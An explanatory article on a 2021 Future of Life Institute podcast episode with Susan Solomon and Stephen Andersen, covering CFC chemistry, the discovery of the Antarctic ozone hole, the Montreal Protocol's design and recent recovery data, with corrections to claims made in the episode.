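# The Future of Life Institute Podcast with Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer (2021)

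## The episode, its guests and the ozone problem

The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) is a podcast episode about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that damage the ozone layer. It covers how scientists found the damage and how governments and companies phased the gases out. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks to humanity, published the episode on 16 September 2021, 34 years to the day after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals. The host, Lucas Perry, talks with the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and the economist Stephen O. Andersen for about an hour and three quarters. The Institute also released a video version and a transcript.

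The conversation follows the order of events. The first 25 minutes cover the rise of CFCs and the 1974 theory that they destroy ozone. Solomon then recounts the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and her own search for its cause, and Andersen spends about half an hour on the treaty and the expert panel he helped run. The last part covers lessons. Perry asks several times about global catastrophic risks in general, but the guests nearly always answer about climate change.

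Both guests took part in the later events but know the earlier ones second-hand. Solomon was 29 in 1985, and Andersen joined the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1986. Most of the slips worth correcting in the episode's first half hour concern events before either was involved.

### The award and its winners

The occasion for the episode was the Future of Life Award, an annual prize of $50,000 per person. Gilgallon (2021) writes in *Special Newsletter* that it honours people who made the present dramatically better without getting much recognition at the time. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds the award, according to *Stephen O. Andersen Earns Future of Life Award*, a press release from Andersen's employer, the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD). Earlier awards went to Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war,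 to Matthew Meselson for his work towards the ban on biological weapons, and to William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov for helping to eradicate smallpox.

Solomon and Andersen shared the 2021 Future of Life Award with Joseph Farman, a British Antarctic Survey geophysicist who died in 2013. Farman's team reported the ozone hole in 1985. Solomon proposed that clouds in the polar stratosphere drive the ozone destruction, and went to Antarctica in 1986 to make measurements that could test the idea. She worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration until 2011, then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021) credits Andersen with founding the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel after the treaty was signed. He co-chaired the panel from 1988 to 2012. His earlier employers included the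 Sierra Club, the Environmental Law Institute and the University of Hawaii.

### What ozone does

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O3) instead of the usual two (O2). High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 242 nanometres splits O2 into single atoms, each of which can join another O2 molecule to make ozone. Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light, which splits it into O2 and a single atom. That atom usually re-forms ozone almost at once, and the absorbed energy warms the air.

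The atmosphere contains very little ozone. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, F. Sherwood Rowland (1995), the University of California, Irvine chemist whose work started the CFC controversy, put it at about three parts in ten million. Some 90% of it is between 10 and 50 kilometres up. At standard temperature and pressure, all the ozone overhead would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick, or 300 Dobson units (100 units equal 1 millimetre).

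This small amount of ozone, together with ordinary oxygen, blocks all sunlight with wavelengths below 290 nanometres. Ozone also absorbs part of the UV-B band, which runs from 290 to 320 nanometres. Less ozone lets more UV-B reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and more harm to plants and animals. Perry suggested that ozone reflects ultraviolet because its molecules are heavy. Solomon corrected him, explaining that weight is irrelevant and that ozone protects the surface by absorbing wavelengths that no other gas in the air absorbs significantly.

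### The wonder chemical

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, chloromethane, propane or sulphur dioxide, which could poison people or catch fire. Exposure could be fatal, according to Jacobsen's *Landmark Lesson Plan*, a teaching text from the American Chemical Society. Thomas Midgley, working for the Frigidaire division of General Motors, led the chemists who found a substitute, dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl2F2), and named it Freon. Andersen dated the invention to 1929. Rowland's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006) dates the first synthesis to 1928, and Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* dates the public announcement to 1930.

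CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are not poisonous to breathe, and turn from gas to liquid at convenient pressures. Manufacturers kept finding new markets for them. Andersen listed pesticide sprays for soldiers in the Second World War, then consumer aerosols, solvents for electronics and aerospace, rigid and flexible foams, hospital sterilisation and asthma inhalers. According to Rowland, demand grew by 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, which compounds to roughly an elevenfold rise. By the early 1970s the world was making nearly a million tons a year.

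CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere because they are chemically inert, the same property that made them safe in a kitchen. Solomon gave their lifetimes as 50 to 100 years, which agrees with the 1995 estimates of 50 years for CCl3F (CFC-11) and 102 for CCl2F2 (CFC-12). If emissions are E a year and the average lifetime is τ years, the stock B in the atmosphere changes each year by E − B/τ. With a lifetime of 50 years, only a fiftieth of the stock disappears annually, so the total keeps growing until it reaches E × τ, or 50 years' worth of emissions. The atmosphere of the early 1970s held about five years' worth. Even if production had never risen again, concentrations would still have grown roughly tenfold, and more for CFC-12.

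Rowland reported that the concentration of CCl3F in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to about 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987.

### Lovelock's voyage

The 1971 figure came from the British scientist James Lovelock. Solomon said in the Future of Life Institute interview that Lovelock "invented the gas chromatograph", but he actually invented the electron capture detector. A gas chromatograph separates a mixture of gases into its components, and the detector registers minute traces of certain substances as they leave the chromatograph. Without the detector, nobody could have measured CFCs at parts per trillion. The 1995 Nobel Prize press release and Rowland both credit Lovelock with the detector, and Rowland wrote that combining the two instruments made measurements of some compounds a million times more sensitive.

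Lovelock first found CCl3F in the air near his home in western Ireland, even when the wind blew in from the Atlantic. He then took his instrument aboard the research ship *Shackleton* on its 1971 voyage from England to Antarctica and found the gas in every sample. The concentrations corresponded to an atmospheric total roughly equal to all the CCl3F manufacturers had ever made, so most of it had escaped into the air and very little had broken down.

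Solomon correctly inferred from the southern end of the voyage that gas found so far from any factory must last long enough for winds to carry it there. She was wrong to add that Antarctica had no stations at the time. The British station at Halley Bay, where Farman's team later found the ozone loss, had been measuring ozone since the 1950s. Her inference still holds, because a few research stations could not account for the quantities in the air.

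Lovelock considered the gas a useful tracer of atmospheric motion. Rowland heard about his results at a meeting in Florida in 1972 and asked what would eventually happen to the gas.

### The hypothesis of 1974

Mario Molina, who joined Rowland's laboratory in 1973 as a postdoctoral researcher, chose the question from several on offer. Neither had worked much on the atmosphere; Molina's field was laser chemistry and Rowland's was radioactivity. They first considered the three ways the lower atmosphere normally removes a gas. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine in about an hour. Rain dissolves others, such as hydrogen chloride, within months. Nearly everything with a carbon–hydrogen bond reacts with hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of water. CFCs don't absorb the light that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water, and have no carbon–hydrogen bonds.

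That left the stratosphere. The molecules drift about at random, and a small fraction of them at any one time is as high as 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There they meet the short-wave ultraviolet that ozone and oxygen keep from the air below, and it knocks a chlorine atom loose:

CCl3F + ultraviolet light → CCl2F + Cl

Because so few molecules are up there at once, the average one survives for decades. This answered the original question, and Rowland (1987), looking back on the work, recalled that it took "an ominous turn" when the two asked what the chlorine would do next. Nearly all of it reacts with ozone:

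Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

If the story ended there, as Solomon explained to Perry, chlorine could never destroy more ozone than the amount of chlorine put in. But sunlight in the stratosphere keeps a supply of single oxygen atoms in the air, and the chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with them:

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom is then free to react again, and the two reactions add up to O3 + O → 2 O2. Each cycle removes one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom that would otherwise have formed another ozone molecule.

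A chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, the gas that most often interrupts the cycle by turning chlorine into hydrogen chloride. It therefore destroys about a thousand ozone molecules before an interruption. Hydroxyl then reacts with the hydrogen chloride and frees the chlorine to start again. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in all, which implies roughly a hundred restarts before the air carries the chlorine back down and rain washes it out. Solomon's "hundreds of thousands" is a little higher. With a million tons of CFCs a year, either figure makes the problem clearly global.

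Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle earlier in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle, but they had not yet published it when Molina and Rowland worked it out independently. Molina and Rowland's new step was to identify a source of chlorine large enough to matter. Andersen told the well-known story of Rowland coming home and telling his wife, Joan, that the work was going well but the earth was ending. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), scientists who knew Rowland, give his reply as "Good, but it might be the end of the world" in their memoir *F. Sherwood Rowland*.

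In 1975 two research groups tested part of the theory by sending up balloons carrying empty containers, with valves that opened at set pressures to collect stratospheric air. The amount of CCl3F in the samples fell with height just as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before. This refuted the objection that CFCs, which are several times heavier than air, could never get so high, and it showed that they break down at the predicted altitudes. Ozone loss itself was much harder to detect, because ozone varies naturally with the season, the weather and the solar cycle.

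### Forecast, attack and boycott

The paper appeared in *Nature* on 28 June 1974, five months after submission, not in April as Andersen thought. He was right that hardly anyone noticed it at first. Rowland wrote that it passed "almost unnoticed" until the American Chemical Society organised a press conference at its September meeting. Andersen credited the publicity to the industry's attack on the two chemists, while Rowland credited the press conference. Rowland's account is first-hand and much closer to the events, though the attack may well have kept the story going.

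Solomon recalled that scientists of the day expected ozone to fall by a few percent in a hundred years, which is at the low end of the forecasts made at the time. Molina and Rowland's own models projected a long-run loss of 10% or more even if emissions stayed at their 1972 level. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues cite forecasts of a 5% to 15% loss at middle latitudes by 2050, assuming enormous growth in emissions. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported the most alarming forecast, a 10% loss within 15 years, by Michael McElroy of Harvard. Solomon's larger point still holds, because none of these forecasts included a sudden collapse over Antarctica.

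The industry's reply was part scientific argument and part smear. Companies said that the evidence was inconclusive, which was defensible in 1975 as a claim about ozone loss itself. Jacobsen relates that they also pointed out that refrigerants would be harder to give up than spray propellants, because they had no obvious substitute. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, took out a full-page advertisement that year. According to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland from an environmental campaign group, the advertisement warned against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence". A senior DuPont official called the science "pure science fiction", and an article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that the two chemists were KGB agents. Andersen spoke of character assassination, and the memoir supports him on the harm to Rowland,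 reporting that invitations to give seminars stopped for almost a decade.

Both guests praised the American consumers who stopped buying spray cans. Andersen called the boycott "quite spectacularly successful", and Solomon contrasted it with Europe, where people kept using them. Neither gave a sales figure, and its effect is hard to separate from what companies and regulators were doing at the same time. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in aerosols, and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, announced that month that it would drop them, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy. Aerosols accounted for about half of all the CFCs consumed worldwide, but CFCs were unusually easy to replace in them, and some manufacturers had already been switching to hydrocarbon propellants before 1974.

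Federal action came more slowly. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for a ban in November 1974, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the hypothesis but advised waiting before regulating. The agencies still proposed a phase-out the next month. The commission released an EPA estimate that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million. EBSCO, a reference publisher, dates the final ban to 17 March 1978. The ban covered CFCs in spray cans, with exceptions for some medical and other uses, but not CFCs used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams or as solvents. According to Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, broader controls did not come until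 after the ozone hole was discovered.

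## What measurements and models show about the ozone hole

### Discovery at Halley Bay

In the early 1980s, scientists expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade, with the first losses near 40 kilometres up, well above most of the ozone, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* by Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, published in *Nature* in May 1985, contradicted both expectations.

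The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone since 1957 at two stations, Halley Bay at 76°S and Argentine Islands at 65°S. It used the Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that compares sunlight at a wavelength ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at one it absorbs weakly. October ozone over Halley averaged about 300 Dobson units for the first two decades. It then fell, and by 1984 the spring layer was about two-thirds as thick as before, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Argentine Islands showed a smaller loss. Solomon's figure of more than 30% by 1985 fits this record. Perry's figure of about 40% in 1982 looks too high for a seasonal average, since the loss was only about a third two years later.

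Farman had good reasons to wait before publishing. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977), Farman had found only small long-term trends at both sites. Perry related that Farman at first blamed the low readings on the effect of the cold on the instrument and ordered a new one, which also showed a steep decline. Perry then had the team taking measurements at a second location the following year. In fact the Argentine Islands record was as old as Halley's, so the team could check decades of existing data. (Perry also said that the team set out in 1957 to measure CFCs, more than a decade before Lovelock first found them in the air.)

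Others were slow to believe the result. Solomon remembered colleagues saying that the British group "must just be wrong". Modellers usually calculated ozone changes for a single column of air at 30°N, and Farman and colleagues complained that many people assumed by default that the results applied to the whole globe. At a 1984 conference, Shigeru Chubachi had already reported unusually low ozone over Syowa, a Japanese Antarctic station, but hardly anyone noticed.

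### What NASA knew

Perry said that Farman also had doubts because NASA had thousands of satellite readings and had reported nothing odd. Bhartia and McPeters reject the usual explanation for this, which is that NASA's software threw the low values away. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, largely agrees with them, though he had told the popular version for years.

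The software used 21 standard profiles to estimate ozone, covering totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged anything below 180 as unreliable but kept the data. NASA was also running about nine months behind, so nobody there saw the October 1983 readings until the middle of 1984. The team noticed the many flagged values almost at once, suspected a failing instrument, and compared the readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 Dobson units, roughly twice the satellite's figure, but its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. Correct readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and in December the NASA team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, by which time the British paper was out.

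Halley's data could have settled the matter sooner, but the British had not sent them to the international archive that NASA used. Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed readings of around 200 Dobson units. The letter went to Wallops, a centre that handled balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team.

Farman was unimpressed by NASA's account. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's article, he complained that the software had flagged some 70% of one October's data and that nobody was looking. The abstract of December 1984 is good evidence that somebody was looking at the data. Still, Perry was right that NASA had reported nothing, though Farman could not have known that in October 1983 this was only because the data were waiting in a queue.

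The satellite's main contribution was to show the size of the hole, which was at least as large as Antarctica. Average October ozone between 70°S and 80°S fell from 333 Dobson units in 1979 to 240 in 1984, according to *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues in a 1988 scientific assessment. Rowland passed one of NASA's maps to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November. Andersen and Gavin Schmidt both credit Rowland with the phrase "ozone hole".

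### Solomon's explanation

Farman and colleagues suspected that chlorine was causing the ozone loss, because the winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed and the Antarctic spring is exceptionally cold. Their proposed mechanism depended on the balance between two nitrogen oxides and did not involve clouds.

The difficulty for any chlorine theory was that most chlorine in the lower stratosphere is harmless. It sits in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO2), which chemists call reservoirs. Solomon tried to make a computer model produce a hole in other ways, with nitrogen from the aurora and with changes in air movement, and failed. Laboratory chemists had seen the two reservoirs react with each other, but only on the glass walls of their apparatus. They ignored the result because they assumed that the stratosphere had no surfaces. Solomon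 knew from polar explorers' reports and from satellite data that clouds do form there in the polar winter. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986) proposed that the same reaction takes place on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the particle and the chlorine gas escapes. When the sun returns, its light easily splits the gas:

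Cl2 + sunlight → 2 Cl

Each chlorine atom can then attack ozone. (The published transcript garbles this step: "CO2, which fertilizes" should read "Cl2, which photolyzes".)

The clouds also remove nitrogen. Nitrogen dioxide normally turns chlorine monoxide (ClO) back into chlorine nitrate, which stops the ozone destruction. In the cold, nitrogen ends up as nitric acid in the cloud particles, and the largest particles sink about two kilometres a week, carrying the acid down with them. The chlorine then stays active much longer.

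The ozone hole depends on clouds that form only in extreme cold. Particles rich in nitric acid begin to form at about −78°C and water ice at about −84°C. The Antarctic stratosphere gets colder than that every winter, but the Arctic is on average nearly 10°C warmer. The northern hemisphere's uneven surface sends large atmospheric waves upwards, which disturb the polar vortex, the ring of wind around the pole, and bring in warmer air. The Arctic clouds have usually gone before the sun returns. Over Antarctica the vortex survives into spring, so cold and sunlight overlap for several weeks. Most of the ozone loss takes place in September. From August to October 1987, Antarctica lost more than 95% of the ozone at altitudes of about 15 to 20 kilometres.

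The Future of Life Institute credits Solomon with finding that "sunlit cloudtops" catalyse the reactions. This description combines two separate steps. The reaction on the clouds produces chlorine gas and needs no light, so it can run through the dark winter. Sunlight is needed afterwards to split the chlorine gas.

### What the first model got wrong

Solomon told Perry that the model produced a hole "not quite for the right reason". The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs single oxygen atoms to turn ClO back into chlorine, and the lower stratosphere has very few of them. Solomon's model used a hydrogen compound, HO2, instead. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina drew attention to a much more effective route, in which two ClO molecules join to form a "dimer":

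ClO + ClO → Cl2O2

Cl2O2 + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O2

The two freed chlorine atoms destroy two more ozone molecules, and the cycle turns 2 O3 into 3 O2 without needing free oxygen atoms. Two ClO molecules must collide to form a dimer, so doubling the ClO concentration quadruples the rate at which dimers form.

The 1986 model lost about 30% of the ozone, matching the observed drop that Solomon and colleagues reported for Halley. But the model reached that total with the wrong final step, so the match was weak evidence for the details of the chemistry. Laboratory work in 1987 gave better evidence for the cloud reaction. On ice containing HCl, at least 5% to 10% of the chlorine nitrate molecules that hit the surface reacted. Earlier experiments on other surfaces had suggested rates tens to thousands of times lower.

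Hartmann and colleagues also discuss why the hole appeared so suddenly when chlorine had only about doubled in 15 years. One proposal is that chlorine passed a threshold. Each HCl molecule that reacts on the clouds ends up removing two molecules of nitrogen dioxide. As long as nitrogen oxides are plentiful, they bind the active chlorine. Once there is more than half as much HCl as nitrogen oxides, the nitrogen oxides run out first and ClO builds up. Nobody had yet tested the idea in a model of the full 20 years, and the assessment called the explanation qualitative.

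### Testing the rival theories

In 1986 there were two main alternatives to the theory that chlorine caused the ozone hole. One was that strong solar activity around 1979 had made extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. This theory predicted unusually high levels of nitrogen oxides inside the hole, and a hole that would come and go with the solar cycle. The other was that air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring instead of sinking. This would carry ozone-poor air up from below, along with more of the long-lived gases that come from the ground. The chlorine theory predicted low levels of nitrogen oxides, little HCl and a great deal of ClO.

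Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo, the American station in Antarctica, in August 1986 to look for the difference. The team used mirrors on a roof to direct moonlight into a spectrograph and measured how much of it chlorine dioxide (OClO) had absorbed. Daylight breaks this gas up quickly, so it is easiest to find at night. The readings were about a hundred times higher than standard chemistry predicted. Solomon did not trust the moonlight data alone. She became more confident after she also found the gas at twilight and the difference between night and day fitted the theory. Other instruments at McMurdo found high ClO, low HCl and low nitrogen.

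The low nitrogen was strong evidence against the solar theory. The chlorine readings were less conclusive about what was destroying the ozone. OClO forms when ClO reacts with bromine monoxide, and that reaction causes no net ozone loss, so the gas only indicates that active chlorine is present. The instruments also took readings upward from a single place, so they gave little information about altitude. Solomon told Perry that the chlorine had no conceivable source other than CFCs. This is a slight overstatement, because some stratospheric chlorine comes from natural methyl chloride, though far too little to explain the increase.

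In August and September 1987, two research aircraft flew from Punta Arenas in Chile into the ozone hole. One of them, the ER-2, measured ClO and ozone simultaneously at heights up to 18.5 kilometres. Inside the disturbed region, ClO was more than a hundred times its level at middle latitudes. In August, air with more ClO also tended to have more ozone. By mid-September, ozone was instead low wherever ClO was high, often down to small details along the flight path. The chlorine had therefore been there before the ozone disappeared. At the ER-2's highest altitudes, ozone also disappeared at the rate the dimer cycle should produce from the measured ClO.

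Measurements from the flights also counted against both rival explanations. Nitrogen compounds were at 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the region and 8 to 12 outside. Long-lived gases from lower in the atmosphere stayed roughly constant through September while ozone fell, which is hard to explain if rising air caused the loss.

The evidence still had gaps. The ER-2 could not reach the upper part of the hole, which extends to about 24 kilometres, and ClO dropped sharply at lower altitudes where ozone was also declining. Chemists also did not know exactly how fast the dimer forms or breaks up. So Hartmann and colleagues wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" a contribution from chlorine, with the weather creating the conditions for it. Their panel included both Solomon and Jerry Mahlman, who had proposed one of the air-movement theories.

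### The world avoided

Scientists use models to simulate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Paul Newman of NASA led the best-known attempt, published in 2009. His team used a model that calculates chemistry and winds together, and assumed that ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year, much more slowly than CFC demand had grown before 1975. In the simulation, global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the 2050s, the tropical lower stratosphere became cold enough for the kind of surface chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and its ozone collapsed. Summer levels of sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitudes more than doubled by 2060.

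Andersen cited this work for the claim that people at most latitudes could not have stayed outdoors for long without protection. The simulation supports this claim for the second half of this century, but it assumes that governments and companies would have kept increasing production for decades while the damage became obvious, which seems unlikely.

Solomon recalled that without the Montreal Protocol, the world would have been about one degree Celsius hotter by mid-century. Rishav Goyal and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019, with three to four degrees of extra warming in parts of the Arctic. CFCs cause most of the extra warming because they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues also included the effect of ultraviolet damage to plants. In their simulation, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, which added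 0.5 to 1.0 degrees to the roughly 1.7 degrees from CFCs.

It is reasonable to infer from these results that ozone loss would have seriously damaged farming, but they don't justify the Future of Life Institute's statement that the averted catastrophe "could have ended agriculture worldwide". That statement is speculation, and the Institute's award page gives no evidence for it. Young's team modelled vegetation in general, not harvests, and had to extrapolate from experiments with much smaller increases in ultraviolet. Plants in their simulation grew less but did not stop growing.

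The figure of 20 million American skin cancers by mid-century is harder to check, as Solomon said at the time. The EPA estimated in 2020 that the treaty and its later revisions will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those skin cancers would occur after 2050, so 20 million by then is plausible, but the EPA total does not confirm it. The EPA also assumed that people would not have changed their habits in the sun.

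### Recovery, and two very different years

Solomon said in 2021 that the ozone layer was "finally beginning to heal". The strongest statistical support came four years later, in a *Nature* paper by Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues. They used a method from climate science called fingerprinting. First they used models to work out in which months and at which heights ozone should increase as ozone-depleting substances decline, and how much ozone varies naturally. They then found the same pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards, and concluded with 95% confidence that the decline in these substances had caused the recovery. Random weather can easily raise total ozone for a few years, but it is much less likely to do so in the predicted months and at the predicted heights. The result still depends on the models estimating natural variation fairly accurately.

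Such a method is necessary because the ozone hole can change greatly from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization, WMO (2026). At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, NOAA (2026) reported. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, compared with about 18.7 million over the same weeks in 2025.

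The weather can explain why the ozone hole was 6.3 million square kilometres larger in 2026 than in 2025, whereas chlorine cannot explain such a large increase in a single year. In August and September 2026 the waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were especially weak, so the vortex was unusually large and more of the stratosphere was cold enough for clouds. Newman estimated that with the chemical levels of 2000 the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger still. The change in weather over one year therefore had a larger effect than the decline in chlorine over a quarter of a century.

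The two rankings also use different measures. WMO's 2025 figure is for missing ozone, while NOAA's ranking is based on the area below 220 Dobson units, and a hole can be wide without being very deep. NOAA noted that the 2026 depletion was less severe than in the record years. In a statement from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2025), Newman said that holes now tend to form later, break up earlier and be smaller. Individual years can depart from this pattern, as in 2025, when depletion began relatively early and then tailed off well before its usual October peak.

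Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment and may change in the full 2026 edition, which is due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), by Reimann, Western, Solomon and colleagues, gives one reason for caution. It concerns feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals and that the treaty exempts from its limits.

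## How the Montreal Protocol worked, by the guests' account and the historical record

The Montreal Protocol signed in 1987 was much weaker than the treaty in force today. It called for halving CFC use over about a decade and did not phase out anything completely. Governments later tightened it repeatedly, using procedures already in the original text.

### The framework and the first limits

Andersen began the story with the Vienna Convention, which countries adopted in March 1985, two months before Farman's team reported the ozone hole. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), sets no limit on any chemical. Countries promised to cooperate on research, exchange information, and take measures if human activities proved likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer. They could add protocols with specific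 obligations later, which let governments join before they had agreed on who would cut what.

The original Montreal Protocol, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989. They then had to cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. For halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires, the Protocol required only that consumption stop growing from 1992.

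The first treaty listed five CFCs and three halons, in two groups, though Andersen remembered it as covering only two chemicals. He said the 50% cut was not hard, because aerosols and cosmetics still made up 30% of use. If that figure is right, ending those uses would have achieved three-fifths of the cut.

Each limit applied to a whole group of chemicals, so a country could make its cuts wherever in the group they were cheapest. The treaty assigns every chemical an ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of the damage one tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Each chemical adds to the group's total the number of tonnes the country consumes multiplied by that potential. CFC-12 has a potential of 1.0 and CFC-113, a solvent, has 0.8, so a country that gave up 8 tonnes of CFC-12 could keep using 10 tonnes of CFC-113.

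The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. Andersen thought part of the treaty's genius was that it cut off the chemical at the source, so everyone who used it had to adapt.

### Start and strengthen

Andersen called the treaty's approach "start and strengthen". From 1990, governments had to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. They could then tighten the limits on listed chemicals through an "adjustment". Without consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. The decision took effect six months after members were notified and bound all of them, including any that had voted against it. Adding new chemicals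 normally required an "amendment", which bound only the countries that ratified it.

Governments used both procedures in London in June 1990. They tightened the limits on the original chemicals "on the basis of assessments", according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) contains the amendment, which required developed countries to stop using other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform, a solvent, by 2005. The amendment listed HCFCs as "transitional substances", which countries had to report but not yet reduce. Governments added limits on HCFCs in 1992, with a final phase-out in 2030.

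The panels also had to decide which chemicals to tackle first. Methyl chloroform and most HCFCs break down much sooner than CFCs, Andersen explained, so cutting them reduces chlorine in the stratosphere quickly. The experts pushed hard on methyl chloroform but tolerated HCFCs for a while because the alternative was to go on using CFCs. Andersen recalled that the world gave up methyl chloroform in about two and a half years. The 1990 schedule gave developing countries ten years longer than developed ones, so his figure is more likely to be true of the main industrial users than of the whole world.

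### Trade and money

Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, so a country could not profit by staying out and supplying members.

Andersen said that non-members would also lose access to the chemicals, which was less true of the 1987 text than of the later London amendment. Under the 1987 text, developing members could not export to non-members from 1993, but developed members still could if they counted those exports towards their own consumption. The London amendment replaced this with a complete export ban from 1993. Both versions exempted non-members that met the limits and supplied data to prove it, so a country could avoid the penalties without joining.

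Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply. In 1987 the other members promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to new technology. The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching away from the chemicals.

The amendment also said that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. A country that could not meet its obligations because the money or technology had fallen short could notify the treaty's secretariat. Other members could not begin non-compliance proceedings until they had met to consider the case. Rich countries therefore had a reason beyond generosity to pay, because otherwise they would find it hard to hold poorer countries to the limits.

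### Andersen's panel

The 1987 treaty called for expert panels on technical and economic questions. Andersen and Vic Buxton, a Canadian official, set up the first technical panel, which became part of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Andersen told the Future of Life Institute that they recruited experts from organisations already committed to protecting the ozone layer, rather than seeking a balance of interests, because these experts needed the alternatives to work. An expert whose employer opposed a new alternative would have become an internal critic.

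Some members could also change the rules that kept the old chemicals in use. Fire standards often required halon, so building and ship owners might not be allowed to give it up. According to Andersen, the chair of the panel's halon committee also headed standard-setting at the National Fire Protection Association, an American body. When the committee found a replacement for one use of halon, the chair had the association decertify halon for that use. Coast guard members did something similar through the UN's maritime organisation, which went from requiring halon on ships to prohibiting it.

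The panel usually looked for replacement solvents, but no-clean soldering removed the need for one. Electronics manufacturers had used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering, because the flux that helps solder stick can leave harmful residues. Engineers from military and communications suppliers, some of whom first met on the committee, developed the no-clean method. Andersen said that it also made the products more reliable, and that the inventors patented it and then donated it to the public domain.

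Andersen helped run the panel, and he gave no dates or quantities for either example. The examples show how the arrangement could work, but not how much it contributed to the phase-out.

One objection is that industry experts were judging their own markets. When a panel calls a substitute feasible, the companies selling it benefit, and Andersen's selection rule kept out the people most likely to disagree. Solomon replied that the panel only advised and governments decided, and that the members were working engineers, not their companies' political leaders.

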